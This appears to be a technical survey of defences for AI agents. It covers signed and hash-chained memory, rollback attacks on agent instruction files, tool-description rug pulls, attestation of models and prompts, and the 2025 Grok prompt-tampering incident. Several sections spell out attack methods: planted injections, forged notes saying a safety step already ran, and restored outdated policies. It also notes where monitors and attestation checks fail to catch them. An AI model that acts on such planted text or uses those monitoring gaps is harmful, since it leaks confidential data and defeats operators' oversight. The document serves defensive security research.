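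Ouyang and Hou tested three scripted attacks. The first planted an entry without a recognised signature, the second added an entry through a route that the agent signs, and the third used laundering. All three worked against an agent with no defence. Signatures alone stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three. The tests involved no language model, so each combination of attack and defence has one fixed outcome, and the results show that the rules work as intended in these cases.

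In a two-session version of the laundering attack, run on real models without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unauthorised tool call in five of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in two of ten. GPT-5.2 never did. With MemLineage, none of the models made the call. The trials were few, but the results suggest that the defence helps. Verifying an entry takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Blocking an action doesn't finish the user's task. In six banking tasks, an agent set up to be gullible completed only two when the gate refused the attacker's payments, and four when the gate instead replaced the attacker's recipient or amount with the values from a trusted bill. The benchmark specified which bill to trust, but a real deployment would need a way to determine that.

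### Chaining the entries

A signature on each entry doesn't protect the collection. If someone deletes the note that says never to send customer data to a certain supplier, the signatures on all the other notes remain valid. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous link in each new one:

link(n) = H(entry(n) || link(n−1))

Changing or removing an earlier entry changes every link after it, as with a register during measured boot. MemLineage uses a related structure called a Merkle log, which combines the hashes in a tree so that a checker can confirm one entry belongs to the log without reading all the others. MemLineage deletes an entry by adding a marker that identifies it and gives the reason for the deletion. The original entry stays in the log.

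*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) applies a chain to a subtler kind of change. It raises or lowers the weight of a memory according to how useful the memory turned out to be, and the weight affects how often the agent retrieves it. An outsider who sees a changed weight can't tell whether the agent adapted or somebody edited the database, so MutMem signs every change and links it to the one before, which takes about five milliseconds. Saidi describes the records as verified or authorised but never as true, because a signature can't make a claim true.

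MutMem also attaches signed labels to memories that its detector flags as possibly poisoned. After calibrating the system, Saidi tested the labels with 100 questions and 500 poisoned passages. Turning the labels on cut the number of questions with poisoned text in the top five search results from 94 to zero and raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 65%. The improvement came from the detector, and the chain only protected the labels it assigned. The detector looks for several passages from one session that share an unusual opening, so an attacker who varied the openings might well get past it.

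A chained log can also be used to check whether a memory is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studies forged notes that contain no instructions. A note might say that a safety step has already taken place, which gives the agent a reason to skip it. Detectors that look for suspicious wording do badly against such notes. Rewording the notes with a language model reduced the protection from one detector, SENTINEL, to zero on every model tested. The paper's defence instead looks for the step in a separate, chained log of the actions that the software ran. This works for claims about the agent's own actions, but it can't confirm a note about the user's preferences.

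### An old memory with valid signatures

Checking a chain can detect entries missing from the middle, but not entries removed from the end. Last month's backup of the memory is still a complete and valid chain, so it would pass an authenticity check if someone restored it. Restoring an old version that was once valid is called a rollback.

*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation's AGENTS.md file tells its agent which security-review service to use. Version 1 approves Reviewer-A, which belongs to an outside vendor. Version 2 withdraws that approval for confidential material and says that embargoed patches (security fixes the organisation hasn't published yet) may go only to the internal Reviewer-B. An attacker with access to the host machine stops the agent and restores all its saved files to their state before the update. The user then asks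 the agent to send an embargoed patch to the currently authorised service, and the agent sends it to Reviewer-A.

The restored file contains nothing malicious, so a scanner has nothing to find. The other checks do no better unless their reference is out of the attacker's reach:

| Check | Result after the rollback |
|---|---|
| Signature on the old file | Valid, because the signer really did sign that version |
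| Hash chain on the host | Unbroken, because the attacker restored the old chain too |
| Pin on the host | Matches, because the attacker restored the old pin too |
| Latest digest on another machine | Does not match |

Running the agent in a TEE doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent has to save its state somewhere outside before it stops. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the host's operator can restart a TEE from an earlier checkpoint and so erase everything the agent has learned since. The operator can also create what researchers call a fork by starting two copies from the same checkpoint and feeding them different inputs, which leaves the agent with two diverging memories.

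Both problems are older than AI agents. Jin and colleagues trace the defences back to Memoir, a 2011 system for protecting the saved state of ordinary programs, and they build on Nimble, a 2023 system that does the same for cloud services. They add a way to decide which parts of an agent's context to protect and when to check them.

### How ElephantAgent keeps the memory current

ElephantAgent protects what Jin and colleagues call the contextual state. At step t it has two parts:

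C(t) = (T(t), M(t))

T is the tool state, which includes each tool's name, description, input and output formats and permissions. M is the memory, which includes the instruction files, the transcript of the session and the agent's own notes. The software puts all this into a canonical form and hashes it:

h(t) = H(C(t))

The state leaves out most of the files the agent works on. A build or a running service may rewrite those files at any time, and if they were included, the digest check would fail even though nobody had tampered with them.

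A component called the Context Guard runs in a TEE together with the harness. The digests go to an append-only ledger on other machines, where several copies of the ledger software run in TEEs of their own. When the agent first starts, the user reviews the tools and the memory. If the user approves them, the guard records their digest as entry 0 of a new ledger. After that, each request from the user goes through these steps:

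1. The guard computes the digest of the tools and memory that it finds on the host.
2. It sends the ledger a nonce and asks for the latest entry. The ledger returns the entry's number and digest, signed together with the nonce.
3. If the number and the digest both match the guard's own, the guard passes the state to the agent. If either differs, it refuses the request.
4. The agent works on the request and calls its tools.
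5. The guard works out what the new state will be and saves an encrypted record of the pending change, but doesn't update the memory yet.
6. It sends the new digest to the ledger. The ledger accepts it only if its number is exactly one higher than the last, and returns a signed receipt.
7. The guard updates the memory on the host.

Suppose the ledger's latest entry is number 8, with the digest 63. The attacker restores the files from step 5, whose digest was 17. The guard reads 5 and 17 on the host, receives 8 and 63 from the ledger, and stops before anything reaches the model. The nonce prevents the attacker from replaying an old answer from the ledger.

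The guard passes along the same copy it hashed, which closes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The numbering handles forks, because if two copies of the agent both try to add entry 9, the ledger accepts only one, and the other copy fails its next check.

Writing to the ledger before updating the memory lets the guard recover from a crash. If the guard updated the memory first and then crashed, the memory would no longer match the latest ledger entry, and the guard couldn't distinguish its own unfinished work from tampering. After a restart, the guard compares the pending record with the ledger. It completes the change if the ledger has the new digest and discards it otherwise. This covers only the agent's state. If a tool made a payment before the crash, the agent may make it again when the user repeats the request.

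People also edit these files by hand. As with pinning, the guard can't tell a user's edit from an attacker's, so the user has to approve each manual edit. The approval contains the exact text before and after the edit. At the next request, the guard puts the old text back into its own copy of the state, checks that the result matches the ledger, and then records the new version along with any other changes. Replaying the approval after a later edit fails because the old text no longer matches. Notes that the agent writes as it works need no approval, which avoids most of the prompts that pinning would cause.

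### Tests against other defences

Jin and colleagues built ElephantAgent into DeepSeek Harness, an open-source harness from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and ran it with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used two attacks to compare it with the unmodified harness and with five other defences.

One was the rollback from Reviewer-B to Reviewer-A. The other was a changed tool description, often called a rug pull. A tool server first offered a harmless description, which passed review, and later replaced it with one containing an instruction to copy internal notes into the agent's request. In both attacks, the researchers put a unique marker in the confidential material and counted the attack as successful if the marker reached the attacker. They ran each attack ten times against each system.

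| System | How it works | Leaks after changed description | Leaks after rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness alone | No added defence | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MemLineage | Signs memories and tracks their origin | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Checks memories against each other with a model | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tool pinning | Pins approved tool descriptions | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
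| ACE | Checks where information in a plan may flow | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Uses a model to extract only the needed data from tool results | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Compares the state with an outside ledger | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rollback column matters most. With no other protection, the model resisted the changed description in half the trials, presumably because the new text looked suspicious, but it never resisted the rollback. A-MemGuard stopped three rollbacks because its model happened to flag the old policy as unsafe for the task, which an operator couldn't rely on.

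The comparison is less fair to the other defences than the table suggests. Ouyang and Hou explicitly assume that the attacker can't compromise the host, where they keep the root of their log, so they never claimed that MemLineage would stop this rollback. MemLineage protects memories, so it doesn't cover changed tool descriptions either. Its official code wasn't available, and Jin and colleagues used a version that someone else had written. Tool pinning protects descriptions, but the two review services had identical descriptions that didn't change, so it would have missed this rollback even if its pins had been on another machine. The results show a gap in what these defences cover, but they don't show that the defences fail at what they were designed to do.

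The researchers also attacked ElephantAgent itself. They edited the memory files, put a proxy between the guard and the ledger, and set up a false ledger. They crashed the guard just after it recorded a change, tampered with the saved history, and tried to restore a state that an earlier recovery had abandoned. They ran 14 variants of these attacks ten times each, and all 140 attempts failed.

Fitting the guard into DeepSeek Harness produced some of the most useful findings. The harness did other work after a plug-in inspected a request and before the request went out. If a tool's definition changed in that interval, the harness would send the new version unchecked. This happened in all four tests without an extra check at the point of sending, and in none with it. Jin and colleagues found such paths by reading the harness's source code. Anyone protecting a different harness would have to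 repeat that work, and missing a single path would let text reach the model unchecked.

### What the protection costs

The agent completed all five coding tasks in all ten trials, with and without ElephantAgent. ElephantAgent increased total time by 3% to 8%. After removing run-to-run variation in the model's response times, the increase was 2% to 7%, or 0.6 to 1.0 seconds per trial. The guard also has to verify the ledger's attestation at initial setup and after each recovery, and this verification took a median of 1.61 seconds.

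Most of the added time went on hashing and saving the state on the agent's own machine. Exchanges with the ledger took only about 60 milliseconds per trial, but all the machines were in one data centre, and a more distant ledger would be slower. The guard rehashes the entire state each time, so hashing takes longer as the transcript grows. At 733 kilobytes, a step took 45 milliseconds instead of 22, and at 2.9 megabytes, it took 97 instead of 23. The added delay is still small compared with the time a model needs to answer, but it could add up for an assistant that keeps one session going for months. Jin and colleagues suggest chaining the transcript so that the guard would hash only the new part.

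### Removing poisoned memory afterwards

ElephantAgent can verify that the memory is the one the agent last saved, but not whether the agent should have saved it. Jin and colleagues tested this by asking the agent to read a software package's release notice before reporting on some code. The attacker controlled the notice and had added a prompt injection, a request to include the agent's current work in its next message. The text arrived as an ordinary tool result, so in all ten trials the guard recorded it in the ledger as part of a valid state, and every later check would have passed.

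Removing the text required an audit of the saved history. The guard saves a snapshot at every step, and the user can export the full history once the guard has verified each record. Jin and colleagues gave this history to another model, GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to find the first step where retrieved text contained instructions that differed from the intended ones. It correctly picked the third of five steps in all ten sessions that contained such instructions, and it flagged nothing in ten clean sessions.

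The guard then restored the snapshot from step 2, checked it against the signed receipt for that step, and made it the first entry of a new ledger. It closed the old ledger with a marker that no real state can match, so nobody could bring the poisoned version back. All ten recoveries succeeded. The median time was 1.8 seconds, most of it spent on attestation.

Recovery is also a rollback, but one that the user orders and the ledger records. It discards everything after the chosen step, including legitimate notes, which the user has to add again. That's a minor nuisance in a five-step session, but if the poisoned text went unnoticed for three months, the user would lose three months of memory. Recovery also can't take back anything the agent has already sent to an attacker.

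An operator could use MemLineage's parent links to recover more selectively. After finding one poisoned entry, they could follow the links to every entry that descends from it, remove them all and keep the rest. That would miss any entry whose parents the agent failed to record. Restoring the whole state doesn't depend on complete links, so it's the safer choice after a serious attack. There is little evidence on how well either approach would work in ordinary use. *Clawed and Dangerous* examined ten benchmarks for agent security, and none measured recovery after an attack.

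Jin and colleagues also tested a file outside the protected state, a copy of the release notice stored among the agent's working files. The host rewrote this copy between two requests. The guard's checks passed in all ten trials because the digest doesn't cover that file, and the planted text entered the transcript when the agent read it. The auditor again found the right step every time, and recovery removed the text from the agent's memory. But recovery restores only the contextual state, so someone also has to repair the file, or the agent may read the same text again.

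### How far the results go

Ten trials per attack is a small sample. An attack that works one time in four would still fail all ten trials about 6% of the time. This hardly matters for the digest comparison, because comparing the same two digests always gives the same result. It matters more for the auditor, because the auditor's answers can vary. An auditor that missed one case in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding all 20 planted texts. Those texts were also explicit instructions, and a plausible false statement, such as a wrong account number for a supplier, would probably be much harder to spot.

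Jin and colleagues also prove that the agent receives only the latest legitimate state. The proof assumes that nobody can bypass the guard, that the TEEs are secure, and that the ledger works correctly. The guard is about 12,000 lines of code, which is a lot of code to trust. In the experiments, the guard and the ledger loaded their secret keys from local storage, whereas a real deployment should release the keys only to software that has passed attestation. The published tests so far cover one harness and one model, and the system's designers ran all of them.

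The design also puts safety ahead of availability by stopping the agent whenever the guard can't reach the ledger. An attacker who can block the network connection can therefore shut the agent down, and so can an ordinary outage. The ledger keeps working as long as a majority of its copies do. In the experiments, three of the five copies ran on one virtual machine, so losing that machine would have stopped the ledger and the agent. An organisation would need to spread the copies more widely. Stopping is the right response for an agent that makes payments, but many people would switch the protection off if it regularly stopped an agent that only tidies up code.

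An attacker can also delete the encrypted history from the host. The agent then has to start over, and the user has to approve whatever memory is on the machine. If the attacker has left the old AGENTS.md there, the user can catch it only by remembering that Reviewer-A lost its approval.

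## Can an outsider verify what an agent loaded?

ElephantAgent lets an organisation protect its own agent from a compromised host. Outsiders, such as a bank that receives a request from a supplier's agent or a patient who describes symptoms to a hospital's chatbot, cannot inspect the files the agent loaded. Without further evidence, they must rely on the operator's word. Remote attestation can supply some evidence, but only about the layers that the operator's machine measures.

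### How each layer depends on the one below

At least eight layers affect what an agent does: the hardware, the host's software, the harness, the model, the system prompt, the tools, the memory and the policy that limits the agent's actions. As with a PC's boot, a measurement is only as reliable as the software that took it. An altered harness could report the hash of the approved prompt and then give the model a different prompt. The chain of evidence therefore has to run from the prompt down to the processor, which signs its report with a key built into the chip.

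In measured boot, each layer hashes the next. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes another way to tie a model to the layer below it. The program that runs the model is packaged with its software dependencies in a container image, but the model's files are downloaded separately. The image contains the expected hashes of those files, and a loader checks every file against them before the model can start. Attestation covers the image, so a verifier who recognises the image's hash also knows which model files the loader will accept. An operator could have a system prompt checked the same way by including its expected hash in the image.

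The model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate chip that produces its own attestation. Someone could present a healthy GPU's report alongside a report from a different machine, so the two reports need a common element. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) requires both chips to use nonces (numbers used only once) that come from the same values. The paper is a public draft from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two companies.

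The evidence also has to come from the machine at the other end of the connection. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a genuine report from a healthy machine while reading the customer's data on another one. The usual defence is to include a hash of the connection's public key in the signed report. Only the attested machine holds the matching private key, so the attacker can't complete the connection. But many companies put a load balancer or web firewall in front of their servers, which often ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one. The customer then sees the key of the load balancer or firewall instead of the attested machine's. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. An operator can avoid the problem with a load balancer that passes encrypted traffic through without decrypting it, or with a second encrypted channel inside the first.

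Finally, the verifier needs reference values. Manufacturers have standard formats for publishing approved firmware hashes, but *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek's slides for the certificate company DigiCert, lists equivalent formats for model weights as work still to be done.

### Omega's report on a single answer

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, measures most of the eight layers. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine inside a TEE. The process has six steps:

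1. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes a small program called the trusted monitor. This hash goes into the processor's signed report.
2. The monitor loads the virtual machine's firmware, and the firmware loads Omega's platform software. A virtual TPM inside the monitor records both, and the boot stops if either hash differs from the reference values stored in the monitor.
3. The platform checks the GPU's attestation and opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.
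4. The user sends a nonce. The processor returns a signed report that contains the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a public key. The user checks the report and uses the key to encrypt later requests.
5. The user sends a request with a policy and a new nonce. If this is the agent's first request, Omega fetches the agent's code, its model and its provider's policy from a registry, hashes each of them and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
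6. The agent does the work. Omega then hashes the request, the user's policy and the result, and combines these hashes with the stored ones in a final report.

The final report links one answer to the model, code and policies that produced it. A company could keep the report with the answer and later show an auditor that the approved model handled the request.

Omega calls this differential attestation because each report requires hashing only what is new. On average over 100 runs, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting a request and its result added about 0.2 seconds. A repeat request to the same agent therefore adds only about 0.2 seconds to the agent's own work, instead of the almost 26 seconds needed to repeat every step.

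Reusing the model's hash saves time, but the final report then shows the model as it was when Omega loaded it, perhaps days earlier. The user has to trust that Omega's internal barriers have kept the model unchanged since then. Omega's design gives the monitor the highest privilege level in the virtual machine, the platform the next one down, and agents and models the lowest, so an agent can't rewrite the monitor's records.

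The prototype didn't include those privilege levels, and the researchers ran their tests without the trusted boot in steps 1 and 2. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time, but the 8.3 seconds for the platform don't measure how long a complete system would take. An automated prover also confirmed that, under the attestation protocol, if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega instance produced the result. The proof covers the protocol but not the prototype's code, and it assumes the chips' own attestation works.

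The paper treats the agent's instructions, memory and tools unevenly. In its sample application, the standing instructions are text within the agent's code, so the code's hash covers them. Omega encrypts long-term memory and gives each entry a number from a trusted counter, which exposes a rollback, but the paper doesn't list the memory's contents among the items in the final report. Tools are also missing from that list, although the paper names tool attestation as Omega's defence against poisoned tools. An outsider could therefore verify the agent's code and model without learning what an external tool server had sent the agent.

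### Checking the agent at an organisation's front door

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* starts with the problem an outsider faces when one organisation's agent sends a request to another's. The researchers measured how often ATI's check on the model, tools and system prompt stops an attack.

The researchers simulated a group of organisations with student records and ran each attack with five wordings on five models, three times each. A panel of language models judged whether the attack had been stopped. The first figure in the table is the share of attempts stopped when *ATI* already verified identities and certificates but did not yet include the check. The second is the share stopped just after the researchers added it. For the altered prompt, the first figure comes from runs with no defence.

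| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the approved model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a search tool with a poisoned one | 81% | 100% |
| Someone adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone plants an instruction in the data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Without the check, the model swap went unnoticed because the substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, still did the task. The altered prompt and the poisoned tool sometimes failed even without the check, because a model refused to do something obviously harmful. Those refusals varied a lot between models, whereas comparing hashes gives the same result whichever model is running. The last row shows that the check reveals little about prompt injection, because the planted text arrives in data the check doesn't cover.

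The 100% figures are for fairly simple substitutions. The monitor identified the search tool by its module and function name, so a poisoned version under the same name might have passed. Vendors offer two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, only as hosted services, so for those the check could confirm which model the agent requested but not which weights produced the response.

The researchers acknowledge that the check, besides running in a single process without signed reports, didn't measure the program, its container or the host machine. It also ran only once, when a request first entered the group, so if the first agent passed the work to an agent in another office or organisation, nothing measured the second agent.

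In the simulation, each organisation's monitor measured that organisation's own agent, so the test did not show an outsider verifying an agent. A package that the researchers released separately comes closer to outside verification. The calling agent's host sends a signed report on the model, tools and prompt, and the receiving organisation compares it with the approved values in the agent's identity token. This would expose an unauthorised edit if the host reports accurately, but a compromised host could sign a false report. The calling organisation also chose the approved values itself. The researchers suggest adding a TPM or a TEE to deal with hosts that sign false reports, but haven't built this.

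### Repeating the check while the agent runs

Both designs measure the agent at startup or when a request arrives. Spina and colleagues think this leaves too long a gap without checks. A machine that passes at boot can later load unauthorised code, pick up malware in its kernel or begin sending data to an attacker, and its original report will still show a pass. Their draft therefore divides the evidence into three layers and includes continued checks after boot.

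The platform layer covers the chips, the firmware and the boot process. The image layer covers the programs and files that the operator meant to load. The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards. The machine normally checks every 60 seconds for changes to important kernel structures, and for programs or network connections that the operator hasn't approved. If the machine stops reporting for twice the normal interval, the system treats it as failed. The draft recommends that a failed machine lose the keys it needs to decrypt its data.

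The draft adds AI controls to these layers. The operator keeps the system prompt, content filters and safety rules in separate files, and the machine hashes each file as it loads. The model's publisher signs a list of the model's files. The operator can also sign a list of databases and documents the AI may search, and runtime checks flag any connection to a source not on the list.

Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, and hashing them at every boot would take too long. The operator instead stores them with authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the data. The machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, so it verifies them in the same pass.

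Sixty seconds is still long enough for an agent to send an email or delete a database. The runtime checks also work at the level of programs and connections. If an agent follows a planted instruction and emails a customer list through its usual mail service, the checks register a familiar program using a permitted connection. Spina and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the framework's scope and say that these checks can't detect an attacker who stays within the expected pattern.

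Withdrawing the keys can also do harm. Trzupek gives the example of an AI model in an MRI scanner, where a sudden shutdown could endanger the patient inside. He recommends acting on a failed check at the next boot or between procedures, and using a safe fallback until then.

Under the draft, an end user can confirm that the hardware is genuine and ask for an overall verdict, but doesn't see the detailed hashes, which go to the application's operator. The operator also decides which containers and prompts to approve. With a passing verdict, the hospital's patient would know that the chatbot had loaded the prompt the hospital or its supplier approved, but not what the prompt contained.

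The patient may also have to trust more companies than they realise. Some attestations lead directly to the chip maker's key, while others pass through a checking service run by the cloud company or the GPU's manufacturer. The draft requires operators to disclose which kind they use, so a cautious user can reject evidence in which the cloud company vouches for itself.

### What each design measures

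The draft sets requirements for products that others would build, and it reports no tests. Readers can still compare its coverage with that of the two research systems.

| Layer | Omega | *ATI* simulation | MITRE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Signed reports from processor and GPU | Not measured | Signed reports from processor and, where required, GPU |
| Host software | Hashed during boot | Not measured | Hashed during boot, with repeated kernel checks |
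| Harness | Hashed | Not measured | Hashed as part of the container |
| Model | Hashed when first loaded | Compared with the approved model | Verified during decryption, with a signed file list |
| System prompt | Covered if it is part of the agent's code | Hashed before the model runs | Hashed when loaded |
| Tools | Named as protected, but not listed in the final report | One tool, compared by name | Covered only if they are part of the container |
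| Memory | Protected against rollback, but not listed in the final report | Not measured | Signed list of data sources, but no control for the agent's own notes |
| Policy | User's and provider's policies hashed | Enforced, but not measured | Safety rules hashed |

The weakest rows are tools and memory, which are also the layers most likely to change after startup. ElephantAgent covers both, so an operator could combine its ledger with a design like Omega's. Nobody appears to have published a test of that combination.

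*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead describes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This could catch an agent that loaded correctly but misbehaves, which a startup hash cannot do. An outsider relying on AEGIS would still need evidence that its monitor was genuine and had recorded all of the agent's actions.

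### Models on someone else's servers

Omega can measure its model because the model runs inside Omega. Many agents instead send their context over the internet to a model vendor and receive text back. The operator of such an agent is also an outsider to the model. The operator could attest its own hardware, harness and instruction files perfectly and still have no evidence about the model.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes that a vendor could make without the customer noticing. The vendor might switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights at lower precision, allow less reasoning or use a cheaper system prompt. All of these changes save money, and if the vendor makes them only occasionally, the customer can't detect them from the text alone.

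Signed responses help only a little, because a dishonest vendor can sign a false record. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records that link a request to its output, which would reveal tampering by a company between the customer and the vendor. The paper states that these records do not prove which weights the vendor used or that the vendor added no hidden prompt.

Customers can check more if they have the model's weights. In *DiFR* (2025), the customer sends test questions with the model's random choices switched off, runs them on a trusted copy and compares the answers. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because the order of a GPU's calculations affects the rounding. In one experiment that *DiFR* cites, 1,000 runs of the same input produced 80 different outputs. However, more than 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) matched. In *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider supplies a compact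 fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. This method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in the paper's experiments.

These methods work well for companies that host openly available models, but they don't work for a model whose weights are secret. Repeating the calculation also requires the complete prompt, so a customer who doesn't know the hidden system prompt can't reproduce the answer.

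A vendor could use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model produced the answer, while keeping the weights and the hidden prompt secret. These proofs take a lot of computation. *Sable* (2026) says earlier systems took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. For a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters, its own method must commit to about 600 billion values, or roughly 37 million for each token. Proofs on this scale may suit an occasional audit, but an agent that calls a model hundreds of times a day would need a great deal of computation to prove every call.

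Running the vendor's model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) has less overhead. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a system that assesses grant applications, so that others can verify, without seeing the model, that the system runs the approved software. This evidence depends on the TEE being secure and the list of approved hashes being up to date. If the prompt is also secret, an applicant can use its hash to check that the prompt was the same in January and March, but not to judge whether it was fair.

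### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The altered prompt required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

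Grok returned to normal after a few hours. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI did not explain how anyone was able to make the change or why the company hadn't noticed it at first. It promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and extra checks to prevent employees from changing prompts without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on them.

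xAI published Grok's system prompts, but outsiders couldn't tell from the published copy whether Grok was using it. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI quoted a line of the system prompt that it held partly responsible. The software developer Simon Willison couldn't find this line in the history of the published prompts. He attributed the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and recommended that the copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

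An automatic update would prevent honest mistakes, but readers would still have to trust xAI's systems to copy the right file. Asking Grok to recite its prompt is also unreliable because a model can misquote its instructions or follow an instruction to conceal them.

To prove that the running service uses the published prompt, xAI could enter the hash of every prompt in a public log that nobody can rewrite, and run the harness in a TEE that attests to the prompt it has loaded. The user's app would send the question only if the log contained the hash of the attested prompt. Outsiders would also have to be able to inspect the harness, because it could load the published prompt and then add an unpublished instruction after it.

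The harness also matters because a published prompt may be only a template. xAI's GitHub page lists Jinja, a template language, as the main language of its prompt collection. Software fills in a template's gaps and evaluates its conditions for each conversation, so the finished prompt may differ between users, and its hash won't match the template's. The attestation would need to cover the template, the software that completes it and the source of anything inserted.

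This system might not have stopped the change in May. Whoever edited the prompt might also have been able to add its hash to the log, and the app would then have accepted it. But the new prompt would have been on public record from 3:15 that morning, and xAI could have required a second person's signature on each entry.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a service with many of these features, Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or a Mac. Apple originally promised, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that a user's device would send data only to machines that can attest to running publicly listed software. It also promised to publish every production version of that software, including the operating system and applications, and to record the measurements in a public log. Researchers can compare the published software with the logged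 measurements.

The user's device decides whether to send data to a server, which is the main difference from a company that only publishes its prompts. If somebody at Apple secretly installed an unlisted version on a server, users' devices should refuse to send it anything. To get around this, Apple would have to list the altered version publicly or also change the software on the devices.

In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the security model stays the same. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and researchers will be able to examine the published programs and test live machines. But Apple said the machines at Google would gain the full set of protections gradually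 during a preview period that summer, so outsiders could not rely on the original promise alone to know which protections those machines provided during the preview.

According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a software hash is meaningful to a cloud customer only when it leads to something like an audit or a published program. A public log stops an operator from quietly installing a malicious version and hiding it afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked. Apple (2026) also publishes a report, involving the auditor Ernst & Young, on the controls for the system that sets up its Private Cloud Compute machines.

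The flyingpenguin security blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders can't rebuild Apple's programs from the published source code and get identical files, so they can't confirm that the source matches what runs on the servers. Researchers can still examine the published programs themselves, though this is slower and requires more skill. More worryingly, the post says that the security firm Trail of Bits audited a similar system at WhatsApp and found eight serious flaws, all of which allowed a machine to pass attestation although the measurement was incomplete. Text that a server fetches after startup, such as a system prompt, could go unmeasured in the same way unless the measured software checks its hash.

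Private Cloud Compute also avoids one of the hardest parts of verifying an agent, which is checking its memory. It is designed to keep nothing after answering a request, so it has no memory from earlier sessions to alter or roll back. For an assistant that remembers its user for months, the user's device would have to check the server's software and also confirm that the server had loaded the latest version of the memory, perhaps by storing the memory's most recent digest.

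## Can attestation show that a monitor was in place from the start?

Companies that offer agents to the public often promise that a monitor checks what the agents do, but customers can't see whether it is running. Attestation can provide evidence that it is, though the monitor may still have started too late or taken its rules from the files it should be checking.

Suppose a harness loads a project's instruction file, builds the context and only then starts the monitor. The monitor can check everything the agent does from then on, but it has no record of what the agent loaded earlier. It could read the instruction file from the disk, but someone may have changed the file since the harness read it. If the monitor takes its settings from the project, anyone who can edit the project can weaken the monitor, much as project settings once suppressed Claude Code's trust prompt.

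Measured boot suggests a better order. The machine measures the monitor first, starts it, and makes everything that loads later pass through it.

### How Windows starts antivirus software early

Malware that starts early in the boot process can hide from antivirus software that starts later. Microsoft's *Early launch antimalware* describes the remedy introduced with Windows 8. The kernel starts an antimalware driver before any other company's software. This driver classifies each later boot driver, and Windows uses the result to decide whether to start that driver. The antimalware driver can also inspect, block or change the configuration data that later drivers use. Microsoft's *Overview of Early Launch AntiMalware* lists the feature for Windows 11 too.

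The firmware, the bootloader and the kernel still run before the antimalware driver, so the driver can't monitor them as they load. Microsoft's *Windows 8* explains that measured boot addresses this by giving the antivirus software a reliable log of what started before it.

A monitor that starts early can still have a lenient policy. By default, Windows blocks only the drivers that the antimalware software classifies as bad, and it starts unknown ones.

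Claude Code gives developers less control over what loads. One hook runs when a CLAUDE.md file enters the context, but Anthropic says it cannot block or change the file. This hook runs in the background, for record-keeping, and doesn't run at all when Claude Code reads an AGENTS.md file directly. Measured boot doesn't block anything either, but it finishes each record before the next component starts. A developer who wants to stop the agent can use a different hook, which runs before the model processes the user's prompt. That hook receives only the prompt, so it would have to read the instruction files from disk again, and they may have changed since Claude Code loaded them (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap).

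### How early is early enough?

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) answers this question with computer-checked proofs for a simple kind of agent. The agent follows a plan that trusted software fixed before the agent read anything untrusted. A monitor allows or denies each tool call. The plan can have the monitor set a lock, which withdraws the tool for sending messages for the rest of the run.

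In Dongol's example, the agent reads an email from an attacker and also reads a secret. The three versions differ only in when the plan sets the lock.

| Order of events | What a planted instruction could make the agent send |
|---|---|
| Email, secret, lock | The secret |
| Email, lock, secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Lock, email, secret | Nothing |

The middle row is the most relevant to startup, because an agent may hold private notes from earlier sessions before it reads its first email. Locking the tool before the agent reads the new secret doesn't protect those notes.

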